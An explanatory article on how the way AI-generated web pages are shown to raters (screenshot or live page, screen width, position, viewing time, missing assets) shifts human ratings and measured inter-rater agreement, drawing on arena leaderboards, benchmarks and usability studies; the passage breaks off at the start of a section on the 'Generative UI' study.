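# How presentation conditions affect human ratings of AI-generated web pages

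## What do raters see when they judge a generated page?

A generated page is a web page or small web application that an AI model coded in response to a person's request, such as "Build a simple chess game". Companies and researchers ask people to rate these pages to rank models and train better ones. Raters judge the page a browser shows them, and a browser can produce quite different pages from the same code, so ratings don't depend on the code alone.

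A page starts as text. HTML holds the words and structure, CSS sets colors, sizes and positions, and JavaScript makes the page move and respond to clicks. The browser reads these files, fetches the images and fonts they refer to, and draws the result in the viewport, the part of the browser window that shows the page. Developers measure the viewport in CSS pixels, each of which may cover several physical pixels on a high-resolution screen. A page may appear as one column on a phone with a viewport 390 CSS pixels wide and as three on a laptop, because many pages contain breakpoints, widths at which the layout changes. A rater who looks before the photographs load sees gaps, and one who never scrolls misses anything further down.

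Presentation conditions are features of how a page reaches a rater that are not part of the page's code. The most basic one is whether the rater gets a screenshot or a live page, which runs in a browser and allows scrolling, clicking and typing. Rating sites usually display live pages in iframes, which are frames that hold one web page inside another, so two running applications can appear side by side on one screen. Each application's viewport is the width of its frame, so on a 1,440-pixel screen split down the middle, both pages are laid out for 720 pixels or less.

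### Scores, comparisons and what they are for

Raters can score a page or compare it with another. In *WebGen-R1* (2026), which describes a method for training a model to build websites, three experienced front-end developers independently scored 101 generated websites on how well they worked and how good they looked. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two pages, usually made from the same request, and says which is better or, in some studies, calls a tie.

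Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, chose comparisons over absolute scores, which they consider noisy. Designers interpret a rating scale differently and anchor on different starting points. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they don't show whether either page is good, and they require placing a second page on the screen.

To turn votes into a ranking, many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at

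P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

An algorithm then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. DesignArena, a public voting site for AI-made designs, converts each strength to a rating by taking 400 times its base-10 logarithm, according to DesignArena's *Methodology*. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. The formula doesn't account for how the pages were presented to voters. If voters tended to favor whichever page loaded first, a model that writes fast-loading pages would gain rating points, and nobody could tell from the leaderboard whether those points came from speed or design.

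Why use people at all? A programmer can write an automatic test for whether a button works. No such test settles whether a page looks good or is pleasant to use, so benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) fall back on human votes. Reward models need the votes too. A reward model is an AI model that learns to predict human preference, and developers use its predictions as the training signal for another model, since people could never rate every page that training produces. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained one on 20,160 pairs of generated websites, each with a human vote. For every pair, the training procedure reduces the quantity

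−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w and r_l are the reward model's scores for the winner and the loser, and σ converts the gap between them into a probability. In plain terms, it pushes the winner's score above the loser's. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to single pages.

Human ratings are also used to check a reward model after training. In *WebGen-R1*, the developers' combined scores correlated with the reward model's at r = 0.762, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Some rankings now use predicted votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records the July 2026 launch of a method that ranks models with reward models based on millions of user preferences. So a quirk in how people saw the original pages can pass from their votes into the reward model, and from there into the pages that the next generation of models learns to write.

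### Five rating procedures

WebDev Arena opened in December 2024. It belonged to LMArena, now called Arena, which runs public leaderboards for AI models. In *WebDev Arena*, Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a visitor submits a request, two AI models each write an application, and the visitor tries both and casts a vote that counts toward the ranking. The programmer Simon Willison reported, in a post also titled *WebDev Arena*, that the two applications ran side by side in iframes.

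Model A won 36.6% of the votes, model B won 37%, 7.8% were ties, and 18% went to "both bad". Vichare and colleagues trace many of them to applications that failed to run properly, for instance because the code relied on a software library that did not exist. So a fair share of the "both bad" votes probably reflect whether anything usable appeared on the screen. Under the site's standing instructions, models also had to draw a gray box with a dashed border wherever they wanted a placeholder image, so voters could see gray boxes where a finished site would have photographs.

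**Code Arena**, the successor, launched in November 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* lists seven steps: the user writes a prompt, the models plan, they generate the site, the system records every action, it renders a live preview, the user votes, and the system adds the vote to the leaderboard. The preview updates while the models are still writing code, so a user who looks early may see an unfinished page. Voters are supposed to weigh whether the application works, whether it is clear to use and whether it matches the request, along with design and taste. The voting options appear only after the user has previewed both results, according to a help page updated in July (Arena, 2026). By June 19, 2026, the front-end leaderboard held 391,241 votes on 90 models (Arena, 2026).

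Chi and colleagues give some idea of how long these voters look. In 6,858 Code Arena votes from July 2026, the median time between the finished pages and the vote was 188 seconds, and the mean was 230. But the researchers kept only votes that took between one and ten minutes, and they dropped ties and pages that failed to build, so the typical voter on the site may well be quicker.

LMArena says that "every UI [user interface] or workflow change can shift human voting patterns", and that it measures these effects before adopting a change and compensates for them. It also started Code Arena with an empty leaderboard, saying that the old votes came from a different environment and scoring system.

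**UI-Bench** used invited professionals as raters instead of the public. Jung and colleagues gave 30 client briefs to ten commercial tools that build websites from text, then collected 4,075 comparisons of the 300 sites from 194 designers, web developers, researchers and others. The sites appeared in iframes, with addresses altered to hide which tool had made them. Raters had to view each entire page in fullscreen mode before voting, so that they would not judge a site by its opening section alone. Fullscreen mode also let them see each page at full width rather than in a half-width frame. Software randomly assigned the sites to left and right, and raters answered one question, with no tie option: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

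The researchers asked each expert for 60 votes in two sessions, preferably a day apart. The totals average about 21 votes per expert, so many must have stopped well short of 60.

*FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely AI models reproduce a given reference page. Raters used a desktop program that displayed two images, with the generated page always on the left and the reference always on the right. They typed a score from 0 to 10, decimals allowed, guided by ten criteria such as spacing, color and text accuracy. The program did not reveal which model had made the page. Because the generated page was always on the left, any effect of position that was the same for every page could raise or lower all the scores but would not change the models' ranking.

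In a separate preference study by the same team, five people compared pages generated by eight models with the real-world pages they imitated, using the same 100 source pages for each model. They recorded a win, tie or loss for each generated page on visual appeal and on how effectively it conveyed its information. Pages by Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 80.0% of the judgments on visual appeal and 62.8% on conveying information. The pages and raters were the same for both questions, so the 17-point difference came from what the raters were asked.

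Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested WebViSE, a method for giving AI models design techniques taken from existing websites, by having four evaluators compare sites that models had built with and without it. Each evaluator saw the original request and two anonymous sites, labeled A and B in random order. Before answering, they had to open both sites, scroll, hover, click and watch the animations. They were told not to prefer a site merely because it moved more. They could choose A, B or "No Preference", which applied whether both sites were good or both were poor. Evaluators preferred the assisted sites for all seven models tested, by margins of 12 to 34 percentage points. Only one person judged each of the 350 pairs, so we can't tell from the data whether a second evaluator would have agreed.

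| Procedure | What the rater gets | Position | Viewing rule | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | Two live applications in iframes | Side by side | Try both, then vote | A, B, tie, both bad |
| Code Arena | Two live previews | Options A and B | Voting opens after both previews | A, B, tie |
| UI-Bench | Two live pages in iframes | Side by side, random order | View each whole page in fullscreen | Left or right, no tie |
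| FullFront, fidelity scores | Two images | Generated page left, reference right | None stated | 0 to 10, decimals allowed |
| WebViSE | Two live websites | A and B in random order | Open and use both | A, B, no preference |

### Confounds

A confound is a factor that changes ratings and can be mistaken for a difference in page quality or in raters' taste. Suppose two people score the same generated bakery page. The photographs load for the first, who gives it an 8. The second sees empty rectangles and gives it a 4. Their scores look like a disagreement about design, but they might have agreed if they had seen the same thing.

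Five presentation conditions could plausibly confound procedures like those above. The first is *format*, or whether raters see a screenshot or a live page. When the WebViSE team tested their method on an existing benchmark, they left out the benchmark's appearance score, which is based on a screenshot of the page as it first opens. Sun and colleagues point out that a static view cannot capture visual effects that unfold through scrolling, hovering or animation.

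*Viewport* differs between studies and, on public sites, can differ between voters. UI-Bench covers only desktop layouts, while *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) rendered its generated interfaces as mobile screens. A model that designs well for phones but poorly for large monitors could do well in the second study and badly in the first, even if both groups of raters had the same taste.

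*Position* means left or right when two pages share a screen, and first or second when a rater opens them in turn. Random placement, as in UI-Bench and WebViSE, keeps any one model from always getting the better spot, but it does not remove the effect of position from an individual vote. If two raters see the same pair in opposite orders and each leans toward the page on the left, they will seem to disagree.

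*Viewing time* varies widely. The 20 participants in the mobile study each judged the same 600 pairs in roughly 2.5 to 4 hours of active work, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair. The median in the filtered Code Arena votes was about eight to twelve times as long. Time per comparison can also leave out earlier viewing of the same designs. On DesignArena, a voter ranks four designs through a tournament of five comparisons, and from the third comparison on, the voter has already seen both designs.

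The last condition is *broken assets*, which are images, fonts, scripts or other files that a page needs but that fail to load. Studies handle failures at different stages. WebDev Arena let voters see failed applications and mark both as bad. The UI-Bench team gave each tool up to two attempts per brief, allowed up to two repairs per attempt for errors that stopped the page from displaying, and used the first version that displayed in full. Chi and colleagues removed pairs in which either site failed to build. This check would not catch a page that builds without error but links to a photograph that no longer exists.

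## How can the way a page is shown change measured agreement?

Presentation conditions can raise agreement by pushing every rater toward the same answer, or lower it by pushing some raters one way and some the other. Neither effect can be detected from the agreement figure alone. This makes it harder to treat agreement as evidence that labels are reliable, as researchers often do, or to treat low agreement as evidence that tastes differ, as some do.

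### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. If two people judge 100 pairs of generated pages and pick the same winner in 68 of them, their agreement is 68%, or 0.68. With more raters, researchers usually average the percent agreement of every pair of raters.

Some of that agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would pick the same winner about half the time. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that two raters could achieve above chance:

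κ = (P_a − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

Here P_a is the observed agreement and P_c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If P_c is 0.5, an observed agreement of 0.68 gives a kappa of 0.36.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that researchers have to estimate chance agreement, P_c. Cohen's kappa estimates it from how often each rater gives each answer. If two raters each pass 90% of the pages they check, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they match on 85% of pages, kappa is only 0.17. Gwet's AC1 is meant for lopsided answers like these. For the same data, its estimate of chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is 0.82. So a kappa from one study and an AC1 from another can't be compared directly.

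Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the answers at random among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters. On an ordered scale, it can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa also works with groups of raters, but it ignores order and handles missing data poorly. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends alpha when the data are ordered or incomplete.

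In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of generated mobile screens, with the two screens in each pair shown side by side. On average, two designers agreed on which screen was better in 62.4% of pairs. Kappa and alpha were both 0.248, which is what the kappa formula gives for that rate when chance agreement is 0.5.

The designers also said whether the winner was "better" or "much better", which made four possible answers. When the four answers were counted separately, agreement on the same judgments fell to 38.6%, kappa to 0.114 and alpha to 0.104. Much of the drop probably reflects how differently the designers used "much better", which one chose less than 1% of the time and another about 94% of the time.

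### A model of one vote

A simple model helps to sort out what goes into a vote. When a rater compares page A with page B, suppose that the rater picks A if

quality difference + personal taste + presentation shift + noise > 0.

The quality difference is how much better A is, on average, for the people who would use the page, in the conditions where they would use it. Personal taste is how far this rater's preference differs from that average. The presentation shift is the amount that the format, screen, position, viewing time or loading state adds or subtracts. Noise comes from slips of attention and passing moods, and it changes each time the rater looks.

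A study records only whether the total was above zero. If raters can also call a tie, the model needs a band around zero within which they do so. The band is narrow for people who name a winner on the slightest difference and wide for those who call a tie unless the difference is plain.

Now take two raters who pick A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, with no tie option. If their noise is independent, the chance that they agree is

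p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.5 + 2(p₁ − 0.5)(p₂ − 0.5).

The right-hand side shows that agreement is above one half when both raters lean toward the same page and below one half when they lean toward different pages. Stronger leanings move agreement further from one half. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons for leaning.

### When every rater gets the same shift

Suppose pages A and B are equally good and the raters have no personal preference for either. Each rater picks A half the time, so two raters agree half the time. If the photographs on page B then fail to load for everyone, and each rater's probability of choosing A rises to 0.8, agreement rises to 0.68. Kappa, with chance agreement set at 0.5, rises from 0 to 0.36.

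These labels are now less valid as a measure of the two designs, even though they have improved by the usual standard, because they record a preference for A that users who get the photographs wouldn't share. Adding raters makes this worse. A majority of three such raters would pick A about 90% of the time, and a larger panel would pick it even more often.

Showing a page differently can lower agreement even when it shifts all raters' judgments in the same direction. If page B were better than page A but its missing photographs made the two seem equally good, raters who would have agreed on B would split evenly instead.

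Kappa removes one kind of shared shift, a constant lean toward one answer. If every rater picks the left-hand page 80% of the time regardless of what the pages look like, percent agreement on "left" or "right" is 0.68, but Cohen's estimate of chance agreement is also 0.68, so kappa is zero. Kappa doesn't remove the effect of missing photographs in a study where such faults hit A in some pairs and B in others. The raters' answers then vary together from pair to pair, which raises kappa just as real agreement would. A leftward lean can also raise kappa if a study shuffles the sides from pair to pair, shows every rater the same arrangement and records which page won, because the lean then favors the same page for everyone.

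### When raters get different shifts

Page A might have a menu that fits on a wide screen (condition X) but covers the heading on a narrow one (condition Y). Raters might then pick A with probability 0.8 under X and 0.4 under Y. If they all have the same taste, this difference is due only to the screen.

| What the two raters see | Probability of agreeing | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both see X | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.36 |
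| Both see Y | 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 | 0.04 |
| One sees X, the other Y | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 | −0.12 |

The kappas assume chance agreement of 0.5. This fits a study with many such pairs, where the page with the troublesome menu is labeled A in half of them and B in the rest, so each rater gives both answers equally often.

Raters with identical taste can agree less often than chance, for example 44% of the time, when their screens differ. Someone who hadn't recorded the screens would conclude that the raters disagree about design. Two people with identical screens but different tastes would also agree 44% of the time if one had a 0.8 probability of picking A and the other had a 0.4 probability.

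Higher agreement under X doesn't make X the better condition for a study. If most of the page's users have narrow screens, the nearly even split under Y is more accurate, because those users slightly prefer B. Raters under X agree more often, but they usually pick A. The shift is also large, since raising A's win rate from 0.4 to 0.8 equals a gain of about 311 points on the rating scale that DesignArena uses.

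Mixing the conditions makes the problem even harder to see. If each rater gets X or Y at random and the researchers pool all the votes, overall agreement is 52%, with a kappa of 0.04, the same as when everyone sees Y. The researchers can't tell from the pooled figure whether all the raters lean slightly toward B or half of them lean strongly toward A. Separating the votes by condition reveals the difference, but only if someone logged the condition. Raters who saw the same screen agree 60% of the time on average, while raters who saw different screens agree 44% of the time.

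Having each rater score a page again doesn't separate their taste from the effect of presentation if they use the same screen both times. Taste and presentation both affect the second rating as they did the first, so the two look equally stable.

This affects how to read the 0.248 for mobile screens. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to personal taste, and they have some direct evidence. Thirteen of the designers explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They disagreed about whether dark or light themes were better, how much information a screen should hold, and whether large photos and illustrations added warmth or got in the way.

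All the designers used the same rating interface, which rules out many presentation differences, so taste plausibly explains much of the disagreement. But their written reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designers could see their earlier votes as they wrote, and even someone who had chosen almost at random would have had to give a reason. The designers were recruited through a university mailing list and online platforms, so they may also have used different monitors, which could partly account for preferences for light or dark themes.

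### Two experts re-judge WebDev Arena votes

Two sets of human judgments exist for the same pairs of WebDev Arena pages. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, produced the second set while building a test for automated judges, which are AI models that rate pages or predict which one people would prefer. They started with 10,501 requests from the site, each with two generated applications and the visitor's vote. They then removed duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests, and requests that called for little interaction.

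They then ran the remaining applications in one standard environment and discarded pairs in which a page failed to start, needed unusual software libraries or was blank. Of the 1,713 pairs left, they sampled 700 for labeling and ended up with 654.

In a trial, two experts re-judged 100 pairs using working copies of the pages. They agreed with each other on 65.0% of pairs and with the original votes on 53.0%. Excluding ties, the figures were 91.3% and 77.4%.

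The researchers then introduced rubrics, each a tree of yes-or-no checks written for one request, covering what the user wanted, what the page should contain and how it should respond. When the experts used human-written rubrics on 50 pairs, their agreement with each other rose to 92.0%. Each rubric took a person about 20 minutes to write, so the team had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rest, with about 30 checks apiece. A third annotator who used AI-written rubrics on the same 50 pairs agreed closely with the labels based on human-written ones.

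| Comparison | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts with original votes, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Expert with expert, human-written rubrics | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| AI-written rubrics with human-written rubrics | 90.0% | 95.1% |

In a later check on a sample of the finished labels, the experts agreed 89.7% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, human pairwise judgments matched the final labels 84.6% of the time.

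None of these percentages is corrected for chance. If the 100 trial pairs had about the same mix of answers as the finished benchmark (269 wins for A, 276 for B and 109 ties), chance agreement would be about 0.375. The experts' 65.0% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.44, and the 53.0% to about 0.25.

The experts differed on 35 pairs, mostly over whether to call a tie. If the right-hand column excludes every pair that either expert called a tie, they chose opposite winners on at most six of the 35. On the other 29 or more, one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie, so they disagreed largely about how big a difference has to be before it counts.

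The gain from rubrics also shrinks when ties are excluded, from 27 points to about 4. Besides the rubrics, the team wrote guidelines that told annotators to name a winner whenever they could see an important difference, and to put working features ahead of looks unless the request was about design. Such rules leave fewer cases that count as ties and give all annotators the same priorities.

In the model, a rubric is a shared influence. It makes labels more valid if its checks match what users care about, but if it leaves out something users value, both experts will overlook it and still agree. Li and colleagues found that some AI-written rubrics were too specific or too broad, and warn that a small pool of annotators may pass on their profession's biases.

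How much of the gap between the experts and the original voters comes from presentation? The settings did differ. Visitors tried the applications in the site's own previews, while the experts used copies that the team had rebuilt in a standard environment, where a font or script could have loaded differently. But a good deal else differed as well:

- The visitors had written the requests themselves and knew what they wanted. The experts had to work it out from the text.
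- Each original label was one person's single vote, which nobody checked.
- Li and colleagues consider the site's "both bad" option ambiguous, since a visitor could pick it even when one flawed page was clearly better than the other.
- The experts were two of the paper's authors. Their shared training and project probably raised their agreement with each other more than their agreement with the public.

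The experts also disagreed with each other on 35% of pairs, so only part of their 47% disagreement with the visitors needs another explanation. The remaining 12 points are the net result of all the differences above and any effect of presentation, so this comparison can't measure the effect of presentation alone. With 100 pairs, each percentage also has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

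The filtering also limits the result because discarding blank pages and failed applications removed many of the pairs in which loading problems would have mattered most. Agreement on the site's full traffic could be lower, or it could be higher because choosing between a broken page and a working one is often easy.

### Why figures from different studies don't line up

Other studies of generated pages report much higher agreement than the designers reached. In *WebRenderBench*, Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked three front-end developers to score pages from 1 to 10 on how closely they matched a reference screenshot in layout, style and content. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, depending on which model made the pages.

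*WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of interactive pages, measured how often pairs of human annotators agreed. They agreed in 88% of 300 cases on whether a page worked as intended (kappa 0.81) and on the visual quality of 85% of 300 pages (kappa 0.77). These kappas look too high for the pass-or-fail answers the paper describes, because Cohen's kappa can't exceed about 0.77 when two people agree on 88% of two-way answers. The published values may come from a finer scale.

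Each functional case also included the verdict of the automated system being tested. If annotators saw that verdict before answering, it could have pushed them all toward the same answer.

*LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures agreement between people and an automated judge. Three people checked 70 generated projects against pass-or-fail criteria, and the researchers compared their majority answer with the majority answer from three runs of the judge. The two matched 85.7% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.793. These figures imply that about 81% of the answers were the same verdict, either pass or fail. If so, Cohen's kappa for the same data would be only about 0.54.

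Majority votes also agree with each other more often than individual raters do, because voting reduces noise. If each rater independently picks A with probability 0.8, two individuals agree 68% of the time, but the majorities of two separate groups of three agree 81% of the time.

Three further studies widen the range of reported agreement. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professional designers scored interfaces from 1 to 5 on eight aesthetic criteria, and alpha averaged 0.368, ranging from 0.328 for color to 0.431 for layout. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) used three crowd workers for each pair of generated interfaces and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525. *ComUICoder* (2026) reports the highest value, an alpha of 0.879, among five people with web development experience who compared pages made by different generation methods.

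| Study | What people judged | Answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Which mobile screen is better | A or B | κ and α 0.248 |
| *AUV-Bench* | Eight aesthetic criteria | 1 to 5 | α 0.368 on average |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* | Which interface is better | A, B, tie | Fleiss' κ 0.525 |
| Lai and colleagues | Match to a screenshot | 1 to 10 | κ 0.69 to 0.83 |
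| *WebRISE* | Visual quality | Pass or fail | 85%, κ 0.77 |
| *WebRISE* | Whether functions work | Pass or fail | 88%, κ 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Interface criteria, automated judge against people | Pass or fail | 85.7%, AC1 0.793 |
| *ComUICoder* | Which page is better | A, B, tie | α 0.879 |

The tasks vary too much to attribute the differences between these figures to whether raters saw a screenshot or a live page. A developer comparing a page with a reference can check whether the logo is in the right place, so personal taste matters little, whereas someone choosing the more attractive of two screens has no such reference. The visual task in *WebRISE* is partly a comparison with a reference, since annotators judged many pages on their resemblance to a sketch or reference page.

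The choice of pages also affects agreement. Peng and colleagues paired screens that two strong models had made from the same description, so the quality difference was probably small in many pairs, which gives taste and noise more influence on the ratings. Their data fit this explanation. Across 20 types of screen, agreement rose with the share of "much better" answers (correlation 0.774). Designers agreed 72% of the time on forms but only 54% to 57% of the time on login screens, camera interfaces, media players and pages of terms.

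So agreement among the same designers, using the same interface, varied by 15 points or more between types of screen. In the worked example above, agreement was 16 points higher among raters whose screens matched than among raters whose screens differed. A comparison between studies that used different pages could easily miss a presentation effect of that size, or show one that isn't there.

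## Do people rate a screenshot differently from a page they can use?

People rate a screenshot differently from a working page when the question is about usability. On ordinary websites, how easy people expected a site to be from a screenshot had little relation to how easy they found it after using it. Screenshots work better for judging looks, although a page that frustrates people can also come to look worse to them. The evidence for generated pages is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have had people rate the same generated pages in both formats.

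People can judge a web page in three ways: visual appeal (how good it looks), expected usability (how easy it looks to use), and experienced usability (how easy they found it after using it). Someone with a screenshot of a bakery's page can judge whether it is attractive and guess whether ordering a cake would be simple, but only someone who has tried to order one knows that the calendar for choosing a pickup date doesn't open. A screenshot can therefore support judgments of visual appeal, at least for the part of the page it shows, and of expected usability, as long as nobody treats those judgments as findings about experienced usability.

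A screenshot would be enough for studies that ask only about appearance. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, for example, told raters to judge qualities such as layout, color and style, and to disregard placeholder text and images that had not loaded. Sun and colleagues gave evaluators live sites and asked which they preferred overall, considering the request, the visual design and the interactive experience. Evaluators given two screenshots and the same question would have had to guess at the interactive experience, and the most obvious clue would have been how the page looks.

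### Looking easy and being easy

Thielsch, Engel and Hirschfeld (2015), in *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, compared how usable people expected websites to be with how usable they found them in use. They recruited 57 students and chose ten working German websites, each from a different field, such as online shopping, recruitment or software downloads.

The students first rated usability from screenshots of the home pages, on a six-point scale. They saw each screenshot three times, for 50 milliseconds, half a second and ten seconds, in an order that varied between students. The researchers mixed in 40 other sites to reduce the influence of having seen a page before. The students then used each live site to answer a set question, choosing from five options with no time limit. They rated usability again, on the same scale and on a seven-statement questionnaire.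 Finally, they looked at the screenshots again and rated how attractive the sites were.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each site and correlated the averages:

| Usability rating given | With experienced usability | With tasks solved | With time taken | With attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 ms | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| After 500 ms | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.75 |
| After 10 seconds | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.19 | 0.84 |
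| After use | – | 0.62 | −0.86 | 0.05 |

Before using the sites, students expected the more attractive ones to be easier to use. These expectations did not reliably match how easy they found the sites, how many tasks they solved, or how quickly they finished. After use, their usability ratings followed performance and were almost unrelated to attractiveness. The questionnaire gave much the same result as the single rating, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.25 between expected and experienced usability.

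The two formats put the sites in quite different orders, although the average score was nearly the same, at 3.80 after ten seconds with the screenshot and 3.82 after use. Order is what matters for a leaderboard, and a study that compared only the average ratings would have missed this effect of format.

Repeating the screenshot ratings wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because raters can be very consistent about a quality that a screenshot doesn't let them observe. Thielsch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which usability ratings from a 50-millisecond glimpse correlated at 0.92 with the ratings people gave on a second showing.

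These correlations are uncertain because they come from only ten sites. With so few, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.76. The researchers also calculated the correlations separately for each student and found the same pattern. The typical correlation between a student's screenshot ratings and performance was close to zero, while the typical correlation between ratings after use and time taken was −0.61.

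The design has other limits. Everyone saw the screenshots before the live sites, so the effect of using a site is mixed with the effect of seeing it for a fourth time. The attractiveness ratings came from screenshots, which may have brought them closer to the other screenshot ratings. The students also did one task per site, and their questionnaire scores correlated at −0.94 with the time the task took. They may have been rating that one search more than the site as a whole, and a different task might have put the sites in another order.

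Even so, the result weakens the case for using screenshots to collect usability labels. Thielsch and colleagues recommend giving people a short task even when a study is about early impressions of usability. They say screenshots may still work for some other purposes, such as expert reviews.

### Visual appeal before and after use

Thielsch and colleagues collected attractiveness ratings only from screenshots, so their experiment can't show whether a site's appeal changes when people use it. *The role of context in perceptions of the aesthetics of web pages* (Van Schaik and Ling, 2009) reports two experiments on that question. *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012) summarizes their designs. In the first experiment, 125 people rated 50 screenshots after half a second and again after looking for as long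 as they wished. In the second, 115 people rated two working websites in the same two stages and then used them.

Some participants also received a context, a reason to be on the page. Iten, Troendle and Opwis (2018) explain the idea in *Aesthetics in Context*, where they modeled their instructions on van Schaik and Ling's. Researchers name a website to visit, then either set a task, such as finding a piece of information (which psychologists call goal mode), or invite people to explore as they please (action mode).

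Context made people's judgments more stable. In the first experiment, it brought their judgments after a brief look closer to those after an unhurried one. In the second, it brought their judgments after an unhurried look closer to those after actual use. After half a second, people preferred the more attractive pages only if they had no context. Ratings of the sites' looks did not correlate with task performance or mental effort, which fits what Thielsch and colleagues found later.

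A likely explanation is that people who know what a page is for look at it with that purpose in mind, even in a still image. If so, showing raters the original request beside a screenshot of a generated page should bring their ratings closer to those they would give after using the page. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiment that included use covered only two sites. The questions also changed between stages. Participants gave one rating of visual appeal after half a second, then answered several questions about order and clarity ("classical" aesthetics) and originality ("expressive" aesthetics) after the longer look. Van Schaik and Ling also measured how stable judgments were from one stage to the next, not whether context makes different raters agree with each other.

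Looks may also matter less once people can move around a site. Iten and colleagues showed 120 people appealing and unappealing designs. After a short look, people were more willing to view or stay on the appealing ones. When they could browse at their own pace, the first impression no longer had an effect, and people with a goal stayed longer whatever the site looked like. The experiment measured behavior, not ratings, and people could only scroll and read the pages.

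*Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* describes two earlier experiments that disagree about how looks and usability affect each other. In 2000, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar had people rate screen layouts for cash machines and then use layouts they had rated low, medium or high on looks. Afterwards, their usability ratings followed the layouts' looks rather than how well the machine worked. In 2012, Tuch, Roth and colleagues built four versions of an online shop, pairing better or worse looks with better or worse usability. Participants saw a screenshot for ten seconds, rated it, and then did four shopping tasks. Poor usability lowered their later ratings of the shop's looks, apparently because it frustrated them.

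A third experiment, the paper's own, used four versions of a patient website for an invented medical practice. Participants did three tasks on each of four occasions. Their usability ratings depended on how usable the site was and how many times they had used it, but its looks had no detectable effect.

The cash-machine result differs from the others, perhaps because its participants used layouts they had already called attractive or ugly and wanted to stay consistent. Attractiveness and expected usability were strongly linked on the ten German sites, but in the shop experiment, changing the shop's looks didn't change expected usability. Perhaps a tidy layout makes a real site look both attractive and easy to use, and neither impression causes the other.

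The shop result suggests that a dead button on a live generated page could lower ratings of its looks as well as its usability, but wouldn't affect ratings of a screenshot of the same page. A study using live pages and one using screenshots could then report different "visual appeal" scores for the same code.

### Two live sites side by side

Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, collected human judgments of live generated sites to train AI agents that assess usability. They had an AI coding agent make eight imitations of each of 137 well-known websites, with invented data behind functions such as search and booking. They kept the 879 that displayed.

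Seventeen people with design training each received 30 pairs of sites, for a total of 510 pairs. Both sites in a pair imitated the same original. They appeared side by side in iframes, and raters had to expand each one to the full browser window before voting on which was more usable. Raters could choose a tie but were asked to try to pick one site. They were given no task and were told to "browse each site freely" and explore as they normally would.

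On average, raters spent about 55 seconds on a pair and clicked 4.65 times, on about three different elements. For pairs with votes from several people, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.308, which means raters agreed about 65% of the time if ties were rare and the two answers equally common. Gao and colleagues don't report how many pairs had several votes, so this alpha could be quite imprecise.

They had expected a good deal of disagreement because the same model made both sites from the same prompt, so the sites were likely to be similar. They also cite earlier research that found design judgments highly subjective.

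A separate check gives the similarity explanation some support. The researchers had the coding agent deliberately damage some of the sites, for example by making actions hard to undo or hiding important elements. Three of the researchers inspected 47 sites without knowing which were damaged. For 75% of sites, all three agreed that the damaged version was less usable. If each gave a yes-or-no answer, any two of them agreed at least 83% of the time on average. This suggests that live use can produce high agreement when the sites differ enough. But part of the gap between 65% and 83% may be because the inspectors had designed the study and knew what kinds of defect to look for.

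The alpha of 0.308 is a little higher than the 0.248 Peng and colleagues found for mobile screens. But the two studies asked different questions about different pages, so the gap doesn't show that live pages make people agree more.

### The "Generative UI" study

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more striking preferences for generated pages. The paper's system answers a question by building a small web page. Raters compared these pages with four other kinds of answer to the same request: a page made by a hired web developer, the top Google search result, plain text, and text in markdown, the simple formatting that chatbots use. Two raters judged each pair and chose left, right or neutral.

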